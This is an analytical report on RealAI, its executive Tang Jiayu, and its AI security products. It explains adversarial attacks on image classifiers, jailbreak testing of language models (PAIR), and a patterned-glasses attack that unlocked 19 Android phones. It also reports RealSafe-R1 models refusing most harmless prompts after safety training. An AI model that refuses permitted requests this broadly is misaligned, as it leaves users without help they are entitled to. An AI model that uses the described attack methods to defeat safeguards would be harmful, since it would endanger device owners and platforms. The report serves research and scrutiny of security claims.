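# Tang Jiayu at RealAI and the company's AI security products

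## Tang Jiayu's role at RealAI and how the company sold AI security

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is a Beijing company that sells tools for testing AI systems, defending them against attack, and detecting forged images, video and audio. It started in July 2018 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to a RealAI recruitment sheet (2025). Tang Jiayu (唐家渝) was a vice-president there in 2021 and later co-founded Shengshu Technology, which makes the video generator Vidu.

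Tian Tian is RealAI's chief executive and has spoken for it in the press from 2021 to 2026. Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was both head of the Tsinghua institute and RealAI's chief scientist in 2021. Zhu Jun, the institute's deputy head, supervised Dong Yinpeng's doctoral thesis, *深度学习的对抗攻击与鲁棒性测评* (董, 2021), and Zhang sat on the committee that examined it. The thesis covers how to attack neural networks and how to measure their resistance, the same problems that RealAI's security products deal with.

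### The basic terms

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, such as stopping a stranger from fooling a bank's face-recognition login, and protecting people from the misuse of AI, such as detecting a forged video of a celebrity selling goods. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English coverage of RealAI uses both terms.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. For instance, glasses with a pattern printed on the frame can make a face-recognition model mistake the wearer for somebody else. In the textbook case, the attacker starts with an input x that the model classifies correctly and looks for a change δ, within a fixed size limit, that makes the model misclassify x + δ. Without the limit, the attacker could swap in a different picture, and the model's mistake would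 not reveal a weakness in the model.

How the attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. *视觉对抗样本生成技术概述* (王, 董 and colleagues, 2020), a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, separates white-box attacks from black-box ones. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal workings. For example, someone who has downloaded an open-source face-recognition model can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change the pixels that matter most. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. A thief with a locked phone, for instance, can only hold a picture up to it and see whether it opens.

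A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that someone has made or altered with AI. One example is a cloned voice used to order an accountant to transfer money.

### What Tang said for RealAI

There is little public record of Tang's time at RealAI, and nearly all of it comes from one newspaper article. In *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出*, 马 (2021) reported for Science and Technology Daily that RealAI launched DeepReal, its platform for detecting deepfakes, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, held from 8 to 10 July 2021. The reporter, Ma Aiping, gave Tang's title as vice-president (副总裁). There is no record of when Tang took the post, what it covered or when he left it.

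Tang argued that regulators struggle to police deepfakes because forging methods keep evolving and online content changes quickly and is easy to hide, so someone has to search for forgeries with technical tools. In Tang's view, two things make this hard. People, including the human moderators platforms had relied on, can no longer spot the fakes by eye. Detection models also have structural flaws, and they have to keep up with forgers' new methods and handle files that have traveled through a messy online environment.

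Tang therefore advised regulators to set up specialist technical detection teams and to treat detection as a moving balance that needs constant upgrading. He also said he expected DeepReal to screen false content online, review the face photographs that people submit, and check whether images offered as evidence are genuine.

The advice is sensible, since a detector that has learned the traces of last year's forging tools may well miss this year's. It would also suit a seller of detection software to have regulators hear it, because a specialist team needs software and keeping up with a moving balance requires a supplier who keeps delivering updates. But Tang's reasoning also undermines his own company's advertising. The same article credits DeepReal with over 99% accuracy on academic datasets and on fakes from popular tools such as the face-swapping app ZAO. It doesn't attribute that figure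 to Tang or any other named speaker. If forgeries change as fast as Tang said, a score on a fixed collection of older fakes is weak evidence of how well DeepReal will detect new ones.

Tang probably appears in one earlier document, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020), an AI security framework that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published in December 2020 under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. RealAI helped draft it, along with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list of drafters has the name 唐家渝 near that of Xiao Zihao, who later spoke for RealAI, and also includes Dong Yinpeng. The list does not match people to employers, but this is very likely the same Tang, working on the framework for RealAI. Which parts he wrote, if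 any, is unknown.

Tang appears in one set of quoted remarks and one list of drafters. Other people made most of RealAI's public statements.

### The case to clients and the press

Zhang Bo supplied the company's programme, which he called "third-generation AI", meaning AI that is safe, reliable and trustworthy. The first generation was systems built on hand-coded knowledge, and the second was neural networks trained on data. In March 2021 Zhang told China Daily that China had made breakthroughs only in image and speech recognition, and that current systems were no help when data or knowledge ran short or information was incomplete and uncertain (Cheng, 2021, *RealAI says next-gen AI needed for China tech edge*). Language models have since taken AI far beyond recognising images and speech, so that part of his argument has dated more than the part about safety.

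As a product description, though, "third-generation" is loose, and it is best read as a research direction that became a brand. It names goals but gives no test for whether a system has reached them. RealAI has also changed the list, adding "extensible" in its 2025 recruitment sheet and replacing "trustworthy" with "controllable" in its 2026 description of itself.

Tian Tian made the commercial argument in the same China Daily article. He said that more and more companies were using data and computing power to grow, and that China's AI market would soon be larger than that of the United States. But he said firms in traditional industries often could not make full use of their data because privacy laws were strict and their working conditions were complicated. He argued that China therefore first had to strengthen AI's basic capabilities and build a new generation of "AI infrastructure" based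 on secure data, reliable algorithms and credible applications. As an example, he said that more secure facial payment would make the whole industry more efficient. He added that many AI systems were fragile and easy for hackers to fool.

This pitch presents security, which a buyer might otherwise see only as a cost, as a precondition for growth. It also treats two problems, privacy and robustness, as one. For hospitals or factories that cannot pool their data, RealAI offered RealSecure, a platform that converts ordinary machine-learning programs into distributed ones that keep the data private. The company sold a separate commercial platform, RealSafe, for robustness problems such as a payment system that a forged face can fool, and likened it to antivirus software and a firewall for AI models. Tian offered no figures to show that either problem was the reason traditional industries were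 slow to adopt AI. Cost, a shortage of staff or the lack of a good use for AI would explain it equally well.

The timing helped, as Chinese regulators had just summoned 11 technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for talks about deepfakes on their platforms. By July, Tian was warning at the Shanghai conference that deepfakes could undermine the image evidence on which police and courts rely, become a weapon in disinformation campaigns between states, or damage military and intelligence operations. He also said that security had become a bottleneck for an industry moving from fast growth to "high-quality development", with demand rising in finance and medicine.

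The sectors RealAI named changed over the years. In 2021 Tian said better AI could be useful in finance, industry, security, mining and "new infrastructure", the Chinese government's term for investment in digital networks and similar projects. Four years later RealAI's recruitment sheet said its products were in use in government, finance, education and security, and that it had several hundred clients, including national ministries and state-owned enterprises. RealAI named none of the clients. The absence of mining and industry from the later list, and the addition of government, may reflect where the sales were, although Tian was describing a market and the recruitment sheet a customer base. RealAI has also aimed a product at ordinary internet users, a browser plugin called RealBelieve that is meant to detect deepfakes. Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud* asked whether such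 a plugin could solve a problem that had cost victims more than $25 million in a single Hong Kong case.

### What outsiders could check

RealAI sells AI security products, so it gains when buyers are afraid. Its warnings may still be true, but it is worth asking which of them an outsider could confirm independently.

The general danger is easy to verify independently. Wang Wei and colleagues, who had no product to sell, described adversarial examples in their 2020 survey as direct evidence of the weakness of deep-learning models. Dong's thesis was academic work that other researchers could examine. Anyone with a public model and the published methods can produce an adversarial example, so a bank that doubted Tian's claim about this danger could have tested it in an afternoon.

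It is harder to establish how far the danger extends to products that people use. In 2021 RealAI announced that it had unlocked 19 phones with specially patterned glasses. Anyone with the phone models and the pattern could in principle test this claim, but it has been repeated more widely than it has been checked. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of slides for CAICT, Wang (2023) listed the phones among recent AI failures, adding the word "reportedly". The slides only repeat the claim, although a reader could take them for official confirmation, and CAICT had drafted its security framework with RealAI little more than two years earlier. There is also a technical reason for caution about such demonstrations, because *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) describes attacks of this kind as effective against face-recognition models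 on their own but less practical against complete systems that also check for spoofing.

Outsiders can only partly check the accuracy figures. In June 2023 Xiao Zihao told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that common detection methods, including training on collections of forged content and looking for inconsistencies between video frames, all reached 99.9% on public datasets. Other people can download public datasets, but to repeat the test they would also need to know which datasets Xiao meant, which data was kept out of training, and how often the detector flagged genuine recordings as fake. Xiao gave none of this in the interview. He also said that accuracy in commercial use was among the best in the industry, and that the technology could stop deepfake attacks during identity checks at "certain" financial institutions. Nobody outside can test either statement without the names of those institutions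 or a count of the attacks that got through.

The claims that RealAI's products were the first of their kind and that it had several hundred clients are the hardest to check. China Daily described RealSafe as the world's first enterprise-level AI security platform and RealSecure as the first privacy-preserving machine-learning platform to work at the level of the compiler, the software that translates programs into a form a machine can run. Whether a product is first depends on how narrowly its category is defined, and China Daily didn't define the categories. Outsiders have no evidence for the client count, but this may be because ministries and banks often have good reasons not to name their security suppliers.

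In March, a China Daily article about RealAI introduced Zhang Bo as head of the Tsinghua institute and a member of the Academy, without mentioning a post at the company. Four months later, Science and Technology Daily listed RealAI's chief scientist among his titles. Zhang probably already held that post in March, though this is undocumented. If so, China Daily's readers took a company officer for an independent expert. His views on AI were surely sincere and he was qualified to give them, but they should not count as outside support for RealAI's sales case.

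Clients in those years had good public evidence that AI systems could be fooled, but very little public evidence that RealAI's products would prevent it.

### Tang and RealAI after 2023

Shengshu began in March 2023. RealAI incubated it jointly with Ant Group and Baidu's venture arm, according to *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* (钟, 2026), published on the technology site IT168. Zhu Jun is its founder and chief scientist. Tang, a co-founder, was chief executive until March 2025, when Luo Yihang joined from ByteDance's cloud business and took over. Tang then became president, in charge of strategy, branding, finance and administration, according to *Shengshu Technology Appoints Former ByteDance AI Executive as CEO* (Zhang, 2025).

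It is unclear whether Tang still holds that post. When Shengshu raised $500 million in July 2026, *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录* (刘, 2026) introduced Zhu and Luo but did not mention Tang. The IT168 article of August 2026 also leaves him out of its passage on the founding team. Neither article reports a departure, and journalists often leave out a company's president when the founder and chief executive are available, so the omissions are weak evidence either way.

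Tang's move took him from a company that detects synthetic video to one that generates it. The two businesses use much of the same knowledge, since building a detector requires knowing how generators work. In 2025, RealAI was advertising for a computer-vision engineer to work on both generating and detecting AI content. But RealAI is in an awkward position, because it sells protection against forged video and also helped start a company whose products make realistic video cheaper for everyone to produce.

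Investors have put far more into generation. Shengshu raised nearly 6 billion yuan between February and August 2026 and was considering a stock-market listing in Hong Kong. On 21 July 2026, RealAI announced two rounds, B1 and B2, that together raised "several hundred million" yuan. 投中网's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a notice on the ChinaVenture news site, lists among the investors a digital-trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group, a seed fund of Tsinghua alumni, and Xinglian Capital (星连资本), which also led Shengshu's February round. 可's *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026) carried the same details in nearly the same words that morning, so both reports probably come from one company announcement. Neither gives an exact sum or a valuation.

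RealAI said it would spend the money on secure and trustworthy systems built on large language models, for use in clients' critical operations. Three weeks later, Tian described the business to Beijing Youth Daily (*这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”*, 2026). The company has built a "red-team" model that attacks other developers' language models to find their weaknesses, and it sells "guardrails" that keep a client's model within set rules.

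## How RealAI and Tsinghua test models for robustness

Before RealAI attacked language models to find their weaknesses, its researchers and their colleagues at Tsinghua did the same to image classifiers, which identify what a picture shows. They published much of this work along with the code, so outsiders can examine it far more closely than anything RealAI sells. The name "RealSafe" can be confusing because it has referred to three different things.

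### Three things called RealSafe

The oldest tool is a free software library for attacking image classifiers and measuring how well they resist the attacks. Dong, Fu and colleagues released it in 2020 with their paper *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. Six of the seven authors were at Tsinghua, and the other, Xiao Zihao, was at RealAI. Tang was not an author. The library was later renamed ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), probably within a year, since *RoBIC*, a February 2021 paper on a competing benchmark, already uses that name.

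RealAI also used the name for a commercial platform that tests clients' vision models. Its launch date is undocumented, but it existed by December 2020, when 魏 and colleagues described it in the CAICT security framework that RealAI helped draft. The platform and the library probably overlap, since a RealAI employee helped write the library, but it is unclear whether the platform runs on the library's code. The library's published results are not test results for the platform.

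*RealSafe-R1* (April 2025), by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues from Tsinghua, two other universities and RealAI, used the RealSafe name for a family of language models. These are versions of DeepSeek's models with extra training to refuse harmful requests, and are not a testing tool.

### How a robustness test works

The tester first chooses a model and decides whether the attack is white-box or black-box. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attackers by what they can observe. A transfer attacker builds a substitute model, finds images that fool it, and hopes they also fool the target model. A score-based attacker can send images to the target and read the probabilities it assigns to each answer. A decision-based attacker sees only the final answer.

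The tester then sets a limit, ε, on how much the attacker may change the image. One common limit applies to each pixel's colour values separately. If ε is 8/255, no colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8, a difference that is hard to see. Another common limit applies to the total change across the image, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

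Next comes the search for the worst image within that limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, f is the model and y is the correct label. The loss, L, grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change.

Finding an exact solution is usually infeasible, so each attack approximates one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recalculates after each one, which usually produces an image that raises the loss further. Other attacks look for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer.

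Finally, the tester counts the errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right before the attack and 40 right after it. Its robust accuracy is 40%. The attack succeeded on 50 of the 90 images the model originally got right, or 56%. The two figures have different denominators because robust accuracy counts all 100 images, while the attack success rate excludes the 10 that the model got wrong from the start. A seller could therefore describe the same result as "40% robust accuracy" or "the attack failed 44% of the time".

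These figures are for attacks that succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. An attacker who wants to pass as a particular phone's owner needs one specific wrong answer, which is harder to get. Dong and colleagues report success at this separately.

### The 2020 benchmark and what followed

Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 "defence models". Three attack methods are counted twice, as white-box attacks and as transfer attacks, and two of the models are ordinary networks with no defence, included for comparison. Eight models classify the small pictures in a standard collection called CIFAR-10, and the other eight classify the larger photographs in ImageNet.

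The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. Each figure is the percentage of images that the model classified correctly, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8/255. NES and NATTACK are score-based attacks.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
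| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Random noise (RSE) | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| Group of varied models (ADP) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

The undefended network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero under changes that a person would barely notice. Adversarial training, or training a model on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, was the best defence in the study. It also helped against kinds of change not used in training. But the two adversarially trained models in the table still got around half the images wrong under the stronger attacks, and they did worse than the undefended network on ordinary images. This kind of training also takes a lot of computation.

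The RSE model adds random noise to its internal calculations and averages the answers, which confuses an attacker who is trying to learn from its responses. It kept 79.7% accuracy against NES, the best in the table, but only 23.5% against a white-box attacker using BIM. How well it works as a defence therefore depends on whether attackers can get hold of the model.

Dong and colleagues argued that researchers should plot curves instead of reporting single scores, because the ranking of two defences can change with ε. TRADES beat PGD-AT against white-box attacks when ε was 0.05 but lost to it when ε was 0.15. Testing at only one of those values would have made the result depend on which one was chosen. The researchers also plotted accuracy against the attacker's effort. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 rounds of an attack and another's after 100, both end with the same score,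 but the second takes more effort to break.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) supports this argument. It examined whether Transformers, a newer type of network, resist attack better than older convolutional networks. Earlier benchmarks gave opposite results, and Liu and colleagues attributed this to the benchmarks' different limits on the attacker.

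In their own, much larger study, they tested 55 ImageNet models. Dong and Zhu Jun listed RealAI as an affiliation alongside Tsinghua. Adversarial training worked much better on Transformers than on convolutional networks, and the best type, the Swin Transformer, kept more than 60% accuracy under a perturbation limit of 4/255. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the 2020 table, which used easier images and a looser limit.

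Liu and colleagues also tested the models on images that were difficult even though no attacker had altered them, such as blurred photographs, sketches and objects seen from odd angles. For a given type of network, adversarial training made the model harder to attack but less accurate on most of these sets of images. This is a problem for anyone selling robustness as a single quality, because a client who protects a roadside camera against attackers could make it worse at handling unusual views. The client therefore needs both tests.

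The software changed too. Dong and colleagues presented the 2020 library in their conference slides as a tool for image classification that worked with both TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common programming frameworks. thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, an undated release from the Tsinghua group's code page, runs on PyTorch and also covers object detection, in which a model locates and names things in a picture. Users can train robust models with it and spread the work over several machines.

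### Why passing a test is not proof

The ADP row in the table shows how a weak attack can make a model look robust. The ADP model scored 56.0% against FGSM, the same as PGD-AT, and did better on ordinary images, so a buyer who saw only those two columns would choose ADP. But BIM cut its accuracy to 12.2%, and NATTACK cut it to 2.4% even though that attack uses only the model's output probabilities.

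Every attack-based score gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness. If an attack leaves 40 of 100 images correctly classified, the model's true robust accuracy is at most 40%, because a better attack might break some of those 40. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that other researchers then broke. Some defences hid the information that the usual attacks rely on, and attackers found ways to approximate it. For this reason, *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Researchers had already re-tested published defences with AutoAttack and found nearly all of them weaker than reported.

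A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. If such a proof covers 25 of the 100 images and the best known attack leaves 40 correct, the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that limit is between 25% and 40%.

But certification lowers accuracy on ordinary images. One certified model in the 2020 benchmark was designed for a much tighter limit, 2/255, and classified only 66.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 92.6% for the undefended network. The proof also applies only to the kind of change it describes. Patterned glasses change a small part of a face by far more than 2/255, so a certificate for faint changes would not protect against them.

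### What is known about the commercial platform

Little public information is available about the commercial RealSafe. According to 魏 and colleagues, it uses adversarial examples to test the security of computer-vision models and includes a software kit that clients can build into their own systems to "reconstruct" incoming images. Reconstruction alters each picture enough to break up an attacker's changes while keeping what it shows. 魏 and colleagues mention compression and noise removal as general methods, but don't specify which methods RealSafe uses.

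The 2020 benchmark gives some reason to doubt this kind of fix. JPEG compression, a simple form of reconstruction, left a CIFAR-10 model with 3.2% accuracy under BIM and 0% under NATTACK. Dong and colleagues found that such defences sometimes did much better against black-box attacks, particularly on ImageNet, and suggested combining them with other methods. They also warned that attackers who know about the reconstruction can work around it. RealSafe may well use something stronger than JPEG compression, but a client would want to see it tested against an attacker who knows about it.

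What the client receives after a test is undocumented. For a client to interpret a "pass", the report would at least need to state what the attacker knew, how much the attacker could change the input and which attacks the test used, and show a robustness curve instead of a single grade.

The CAICT framework gives a fairly modest account of this market, in which deepfake detection already had industrial products but attack and defence with adversarial examples was still moving from academic research to commercial use. A year later, China Daily (2021) made a much stronger claim about a RealAI platform, built with technical support from Tsinghua, that combined attack and defence, private computing and deepfake detection. The article credited the platform with "effectively ensuring" the safety of AI in government, finance and critical infrastructure, but gave no test results. The platform seems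 to be several RealAI products sold together, probably including RealSafe.

### From images to language models

RealAI's documented work on language models came after Tang had moved to Shengshu. The basic test is still to search for inputs that make the model fail and count the failures. But ε has no natural equivalent, since an attacker can type anything, and deciding what counts as a failure takes judgement. The usual worry is a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

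DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download, was an obvious candidate for safety improvements. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues noticed that R1's written reasoning often identified a request as dangerous, but the model still helped.

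To address this, Zhang and colleagues used R1 to generate safety training examples. They gave it harmful prompts, instructed it to look for risks and refuse when these were clear, and kept only the explicit refusals. This produced 15,000 examples, 10,000 from plainly harmful requests and 5,000 from jailbreaks, which they used to train five smaller DeepSeek models. Because R1 had written the reasoning, the examples matched the style these models already used, and the researchers expected this to protect the models' reasoning ability.

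The models became safer. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful help, the largest model (32 billion parameters) went from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain harmful requests. Under a jailbreak method called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, its score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still get harmful help. The model still complied fully with 31.8% of a set of harmful prompts from real conversations, down from 49.8%.

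The models kept most of their reasoning ability. The 32-billion-parameter model's average over five general tests rose from 69.65 to 70.32, but the whole gain came from a truthfulness test. Its average on the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, fell by about one point. Programming scores fell at all five model sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

The bigger drawback of the training was that the models refused more harmless requests. The next table shows the percentage of prompts from a test called XSTest that each model refused outright before and after the training.

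| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 |
| 7 billion | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| 8 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 |
| 14 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 |
| 32 billion | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 |

Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals of safe prompts "slight". The rate almost quadrupled for the largest model, which makes that description hard to accept, and it is plainly wrong for the 7-billion-parameter model, which refused nearly everything. The smaller model's 98% score on unsafe prompts therefore shows little ability to tell them from safe ones. It was also the only version on RealAI's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face soon after the release. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately tricky, such as a question about how best to "execute" a risky plan, so the models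 would probably refuse fewer everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusals probably increased because the training data contained no harmless requests for the models to practise answering.

By August 2026 RealAI was selling the same two activities, attack and repair, as a service. Beijing Youth Daily reported that Tian Tian's red-team model and guardrails are meant to deal with false statements, bias, data leaks and malicious instructions slipped into a model's input. Tian also hoped to develop security products for AI that controls robots. The newspaper did not explain how the red-team model or the guardrails work. The red-team model may use one language model to attack another, as PAIR does. The guardrails could be filters around a client's model, extra training like that of RealSafe-R1, or both.

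The article also gives no results for how many harmful requests get past the guardrails or how many harmless ones they block. Given RealSafe-R1, a client should ask for both figures.

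## The attack on face recognition and what it showed

In January 2021, RealAI reported its best-known demonstration, in which it unlocked 19 phones with patterned glasses. The significance of that result depends on how phones identify faces.

### How a phone recognises a face

*Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019), a paper from a Tencent security lab, describes four steps in a biometric login. The device captures an image, prepares it, checks that it comes from a living person (liveness detection), and compares the face with the one on record.

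For the comparison, a neural network turns the picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Training teaches the network to give similar vectors to pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors to pictures of different people. When the owner first sets up face unlock, the phone stores a vector, e. At each later attempt it computes a new vector, v, and measures how close the two are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

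s = (v · e) / (‖v‖ ‖e‖)

The score s is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The phone unlocks if s is at least the threshold τ.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.6, the owner usually scores 0.85 and a stranger scores 0.15. The phone unlocks for the owner and stays locked for the stranger. The manufacturer could raise τ to 0.9 to keep out more strangers, but then the phone would usually reject its owner too. Every face-unlock system has this trade-off, and because people unlock their phones dozens of times a day, the threshold has to be low enough that the phone rarely rejects its owner.

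The comparison can't tell a person from a good photograph of that person because both produce nearly the same vector, so systems need liveness detection. *Review on face liveness detection* (2022) lists the usual tricks it must catch as printed photos, videos played on a screen and three-dimensional masks. Some checks require the user to blink or turn their head, some detect the texture of paper or the glare of a screen, and some use extra sensors. The review found that methods combining several kinds of sensor data were the most accurate.

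### Why a pattern near the eyes can work

In the example above, the stranger needs to raise their score from 0.15 to 0.6. The attacker searches for a pattern that does this in the same way as in attacks on image classifiers, with two differences. The attacker changes only a small part of the picture, but by a large amount, and has to match one particular person's vector.

Face-recognition models tend to rely heavily on the area around the eyes, so it is a good place for the pattern. The pattern only has to push the numbers in v towards those in e, and the wearer doesn't have to look like the owner to a human observer. This is harder with a physical object than in an image file, since the printer, the lighting and the angle of the head all alter what the camera records.

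Glasses also have an advantage over a photograph because the person wearing them is alive, has a real head and can blink when asked. A liveness check that looks only for those things will pass the attacker, though a check that looks for printed material on the face might still stop them.

### The 2021 test

*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021), published on the news site CnTechPost on 28 January, describes RealAI's test of 20 phones. Nineteen were Android phones from the five largest Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to a flagship released the previous month. The other was an iPhone 11. The researchers generated a pattern from a photo of the target and attached a printed copy to a glasses frame. All 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes, but the iPhone did not.

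Two months later Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a state newspaper, gave the same account of the 19 phones and attributed it to unnamed RealAI researchers (兰, 2021, *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业*). The article names only one person at RealAI, Zhang Xudong, a senior product manager who discussed the wider threat.

Two weaker sources, both reposts, say that the researchers enrolled the same face on every phone. They are *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a condensed article from Java Architect Essentials, and *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, from 21CTO. The 21CTO article adds that the team did further tests with "various users" but gives no numbers for them, so only the single-face test has a result that readers can assess.

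RealAI also said it had passed the face checks of more than ten government and financial apps. This is potentially more serious than unlocking a phone, because such apps use face recognition to verify users' identities. Kang reported that the team had impersonated a phone's owner and opened a bank account online, but 兰 reported only that an attacker who also had details such as the owner's identity number could do so. There is no count of the apps whose checks the team failed to pass, so the success rate is unknown.

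Neither article includes a reply from a phone maker, but neither names a phone model or app, so no company had a specific accusation to answer. Withholding the names may have been responsible, since it gave the makers time to fix the problem, but owners couldn't find out whether their phones were affected.

### What 19 out of 19 can support

If the claim is true, it proves that the attack was possible on those phones, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

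If the 19 phones were a random sample of Android phones, and a share p of all Android phones would resist the glasses, the chance of all 19 opening would be (1 − p)¹⁹. When p is 15%, that chance is about 5%. So even if all 19 opened, roughly 15% of Android phones could still resist the glasses, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The phones were not a random sample, though, and may not have been 19 separate tests. Phone makers can buy face-unlock software from outside suppliers. In 2019, Biometric Update's *Megvii demos facial biometrics for Android devices at CES debut* described one such product, which its Chinese maker, Megvii, said would run on any Android device. It is unknown whether any of RealAI's 19 phones used it. If each of the five brands used one recognition model across its whole range, RealAI would have tested five models, and five successes out of five are compatible with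 a resistance rate as high as 45%.

Zhang Xudong gave a reason to take this possibility seriously when he told 兰 that the industry relied on a few fixed, very similar methods. He worried that criminals could attack all kinds of apps if someone released a free tool. He was probably right that similarity makes an attack more dangerous, because one pattern may then work in many places, but it also makes a long list of unlocked phones weaker evidence.

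The same goes for apps, which often get their face recognition from ready-made software kits. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong examined 18 kits for mobile apps and found security flaws in 11 (CUHK, 2023). A flaw in a kit can affect every app built with it, so the ten or more apps in RealAI's attack may have had only a few different weaknesses among them.

Using one face is a bigger limitation. Some pairs of people look more alike than others, and the pattern has to raise the score much less for a tester who already scores 0.4 against the owner than for one who scores 0.15. Neither Kang nor 兰 reports how similar RealAI's tester and target were. At the security company IOActive, Gonzalez and Moles (2022) tested phones that recognise faces with an ordinary front camera, in *Facial Recognition Research*. They got past the face check on every device for at least one participant,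 according to IOActive's summary, *Biometric Hacking* (2022). A phone could be bypassed by that measure and still resist the attack for most people.

The published accounts also lack a control test. To show that the calculated pattern caused the phones to unlock, RealAI would need to report what happened when the same person tried the phones in plain glasses, and in glasses with an ordinary photo of the owner's eyes attached. It would also help to know how many of the phones a flat photo of the owner would unlock.

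Quite a few of the phones in RealAI's test might have opened for an ordinary printed photo. The British consumer group Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled 133 of them (64%) this way, according to Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* (2026). Phones from Honor, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi were among those that failed. Which? tested later phones, chosen for British buyers, so the 64% figure can't simply be applied to RealAI's test. But a phone that opens for a photo has a more basic problem than vulnerability to adversarial examples, and the remedy is better liveness detection.

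Which? also got replies from phone makers, which the coverage of RealAI lacks. Honor said photos, videos or silicone masks could trick two-dimensional systems, and that it regarded the feature as a convenience, not a way to authorise sensitive transactions. Motorola likewise said it had built face unlock mainly for convenience. Fairphone pointed out that Android blocks its type of face unlock from financial apps. This is a reasonable defence of banking on those phones, but a thief who gets past the lock screen can still read messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords.

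### Why the iPhone may have resisted

The likely explanation is depth sensing. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to map its shape, while most Android phones take a flat picture. Zhang Xudong also urged phone makers to support three-dimensional face recognition.

But depth sensing does not automatically stop an attacker wearing glasses. As the table shows, the result depends on how the system uses the depth information.

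| What the system checks | A photo held up to the phone | A living attacker in patterned glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the face moves or blinks | Usually fails | Can pass |
| Whether the object has the depth of a head | Fails | Can pass |
| Whether the shape matches the owner's face | Fails | Likely to fail if the two faces differ enough |
| How the face looks in infrared | Likely to fail | May fail, because printed ink can look different in infrared |

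Face ID might therefore have rejected RealAI's tester because the rest of the face was the wrong shape, or because the pattern did not show up properly in infrared. Some evidence counts against the simplest depth explanation. In 2019, 9to5Mac reported that Tencent researchers had found that Face ID took no three-dimensional information from the area around the eyes when it recognised that the user was wearing glasses. If that was still true of the iPhone 11, released later that year, Face ID was not using depth data from the area where RealAI put its pattern.

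The iPhone may have resisted the attack for reasons unrelated to its sensors. Apple designs its own recognition system, and a pattern that works on similar Android models might not work on Apple's. Apple may also have set a stricter threshold. One failed attempt on one iPhone cannot show which explanation is correct, and neither Kang nor 兰 reports a follow-up experiment that could, such as showing the same pattern to an Android phone with a depth sensor.

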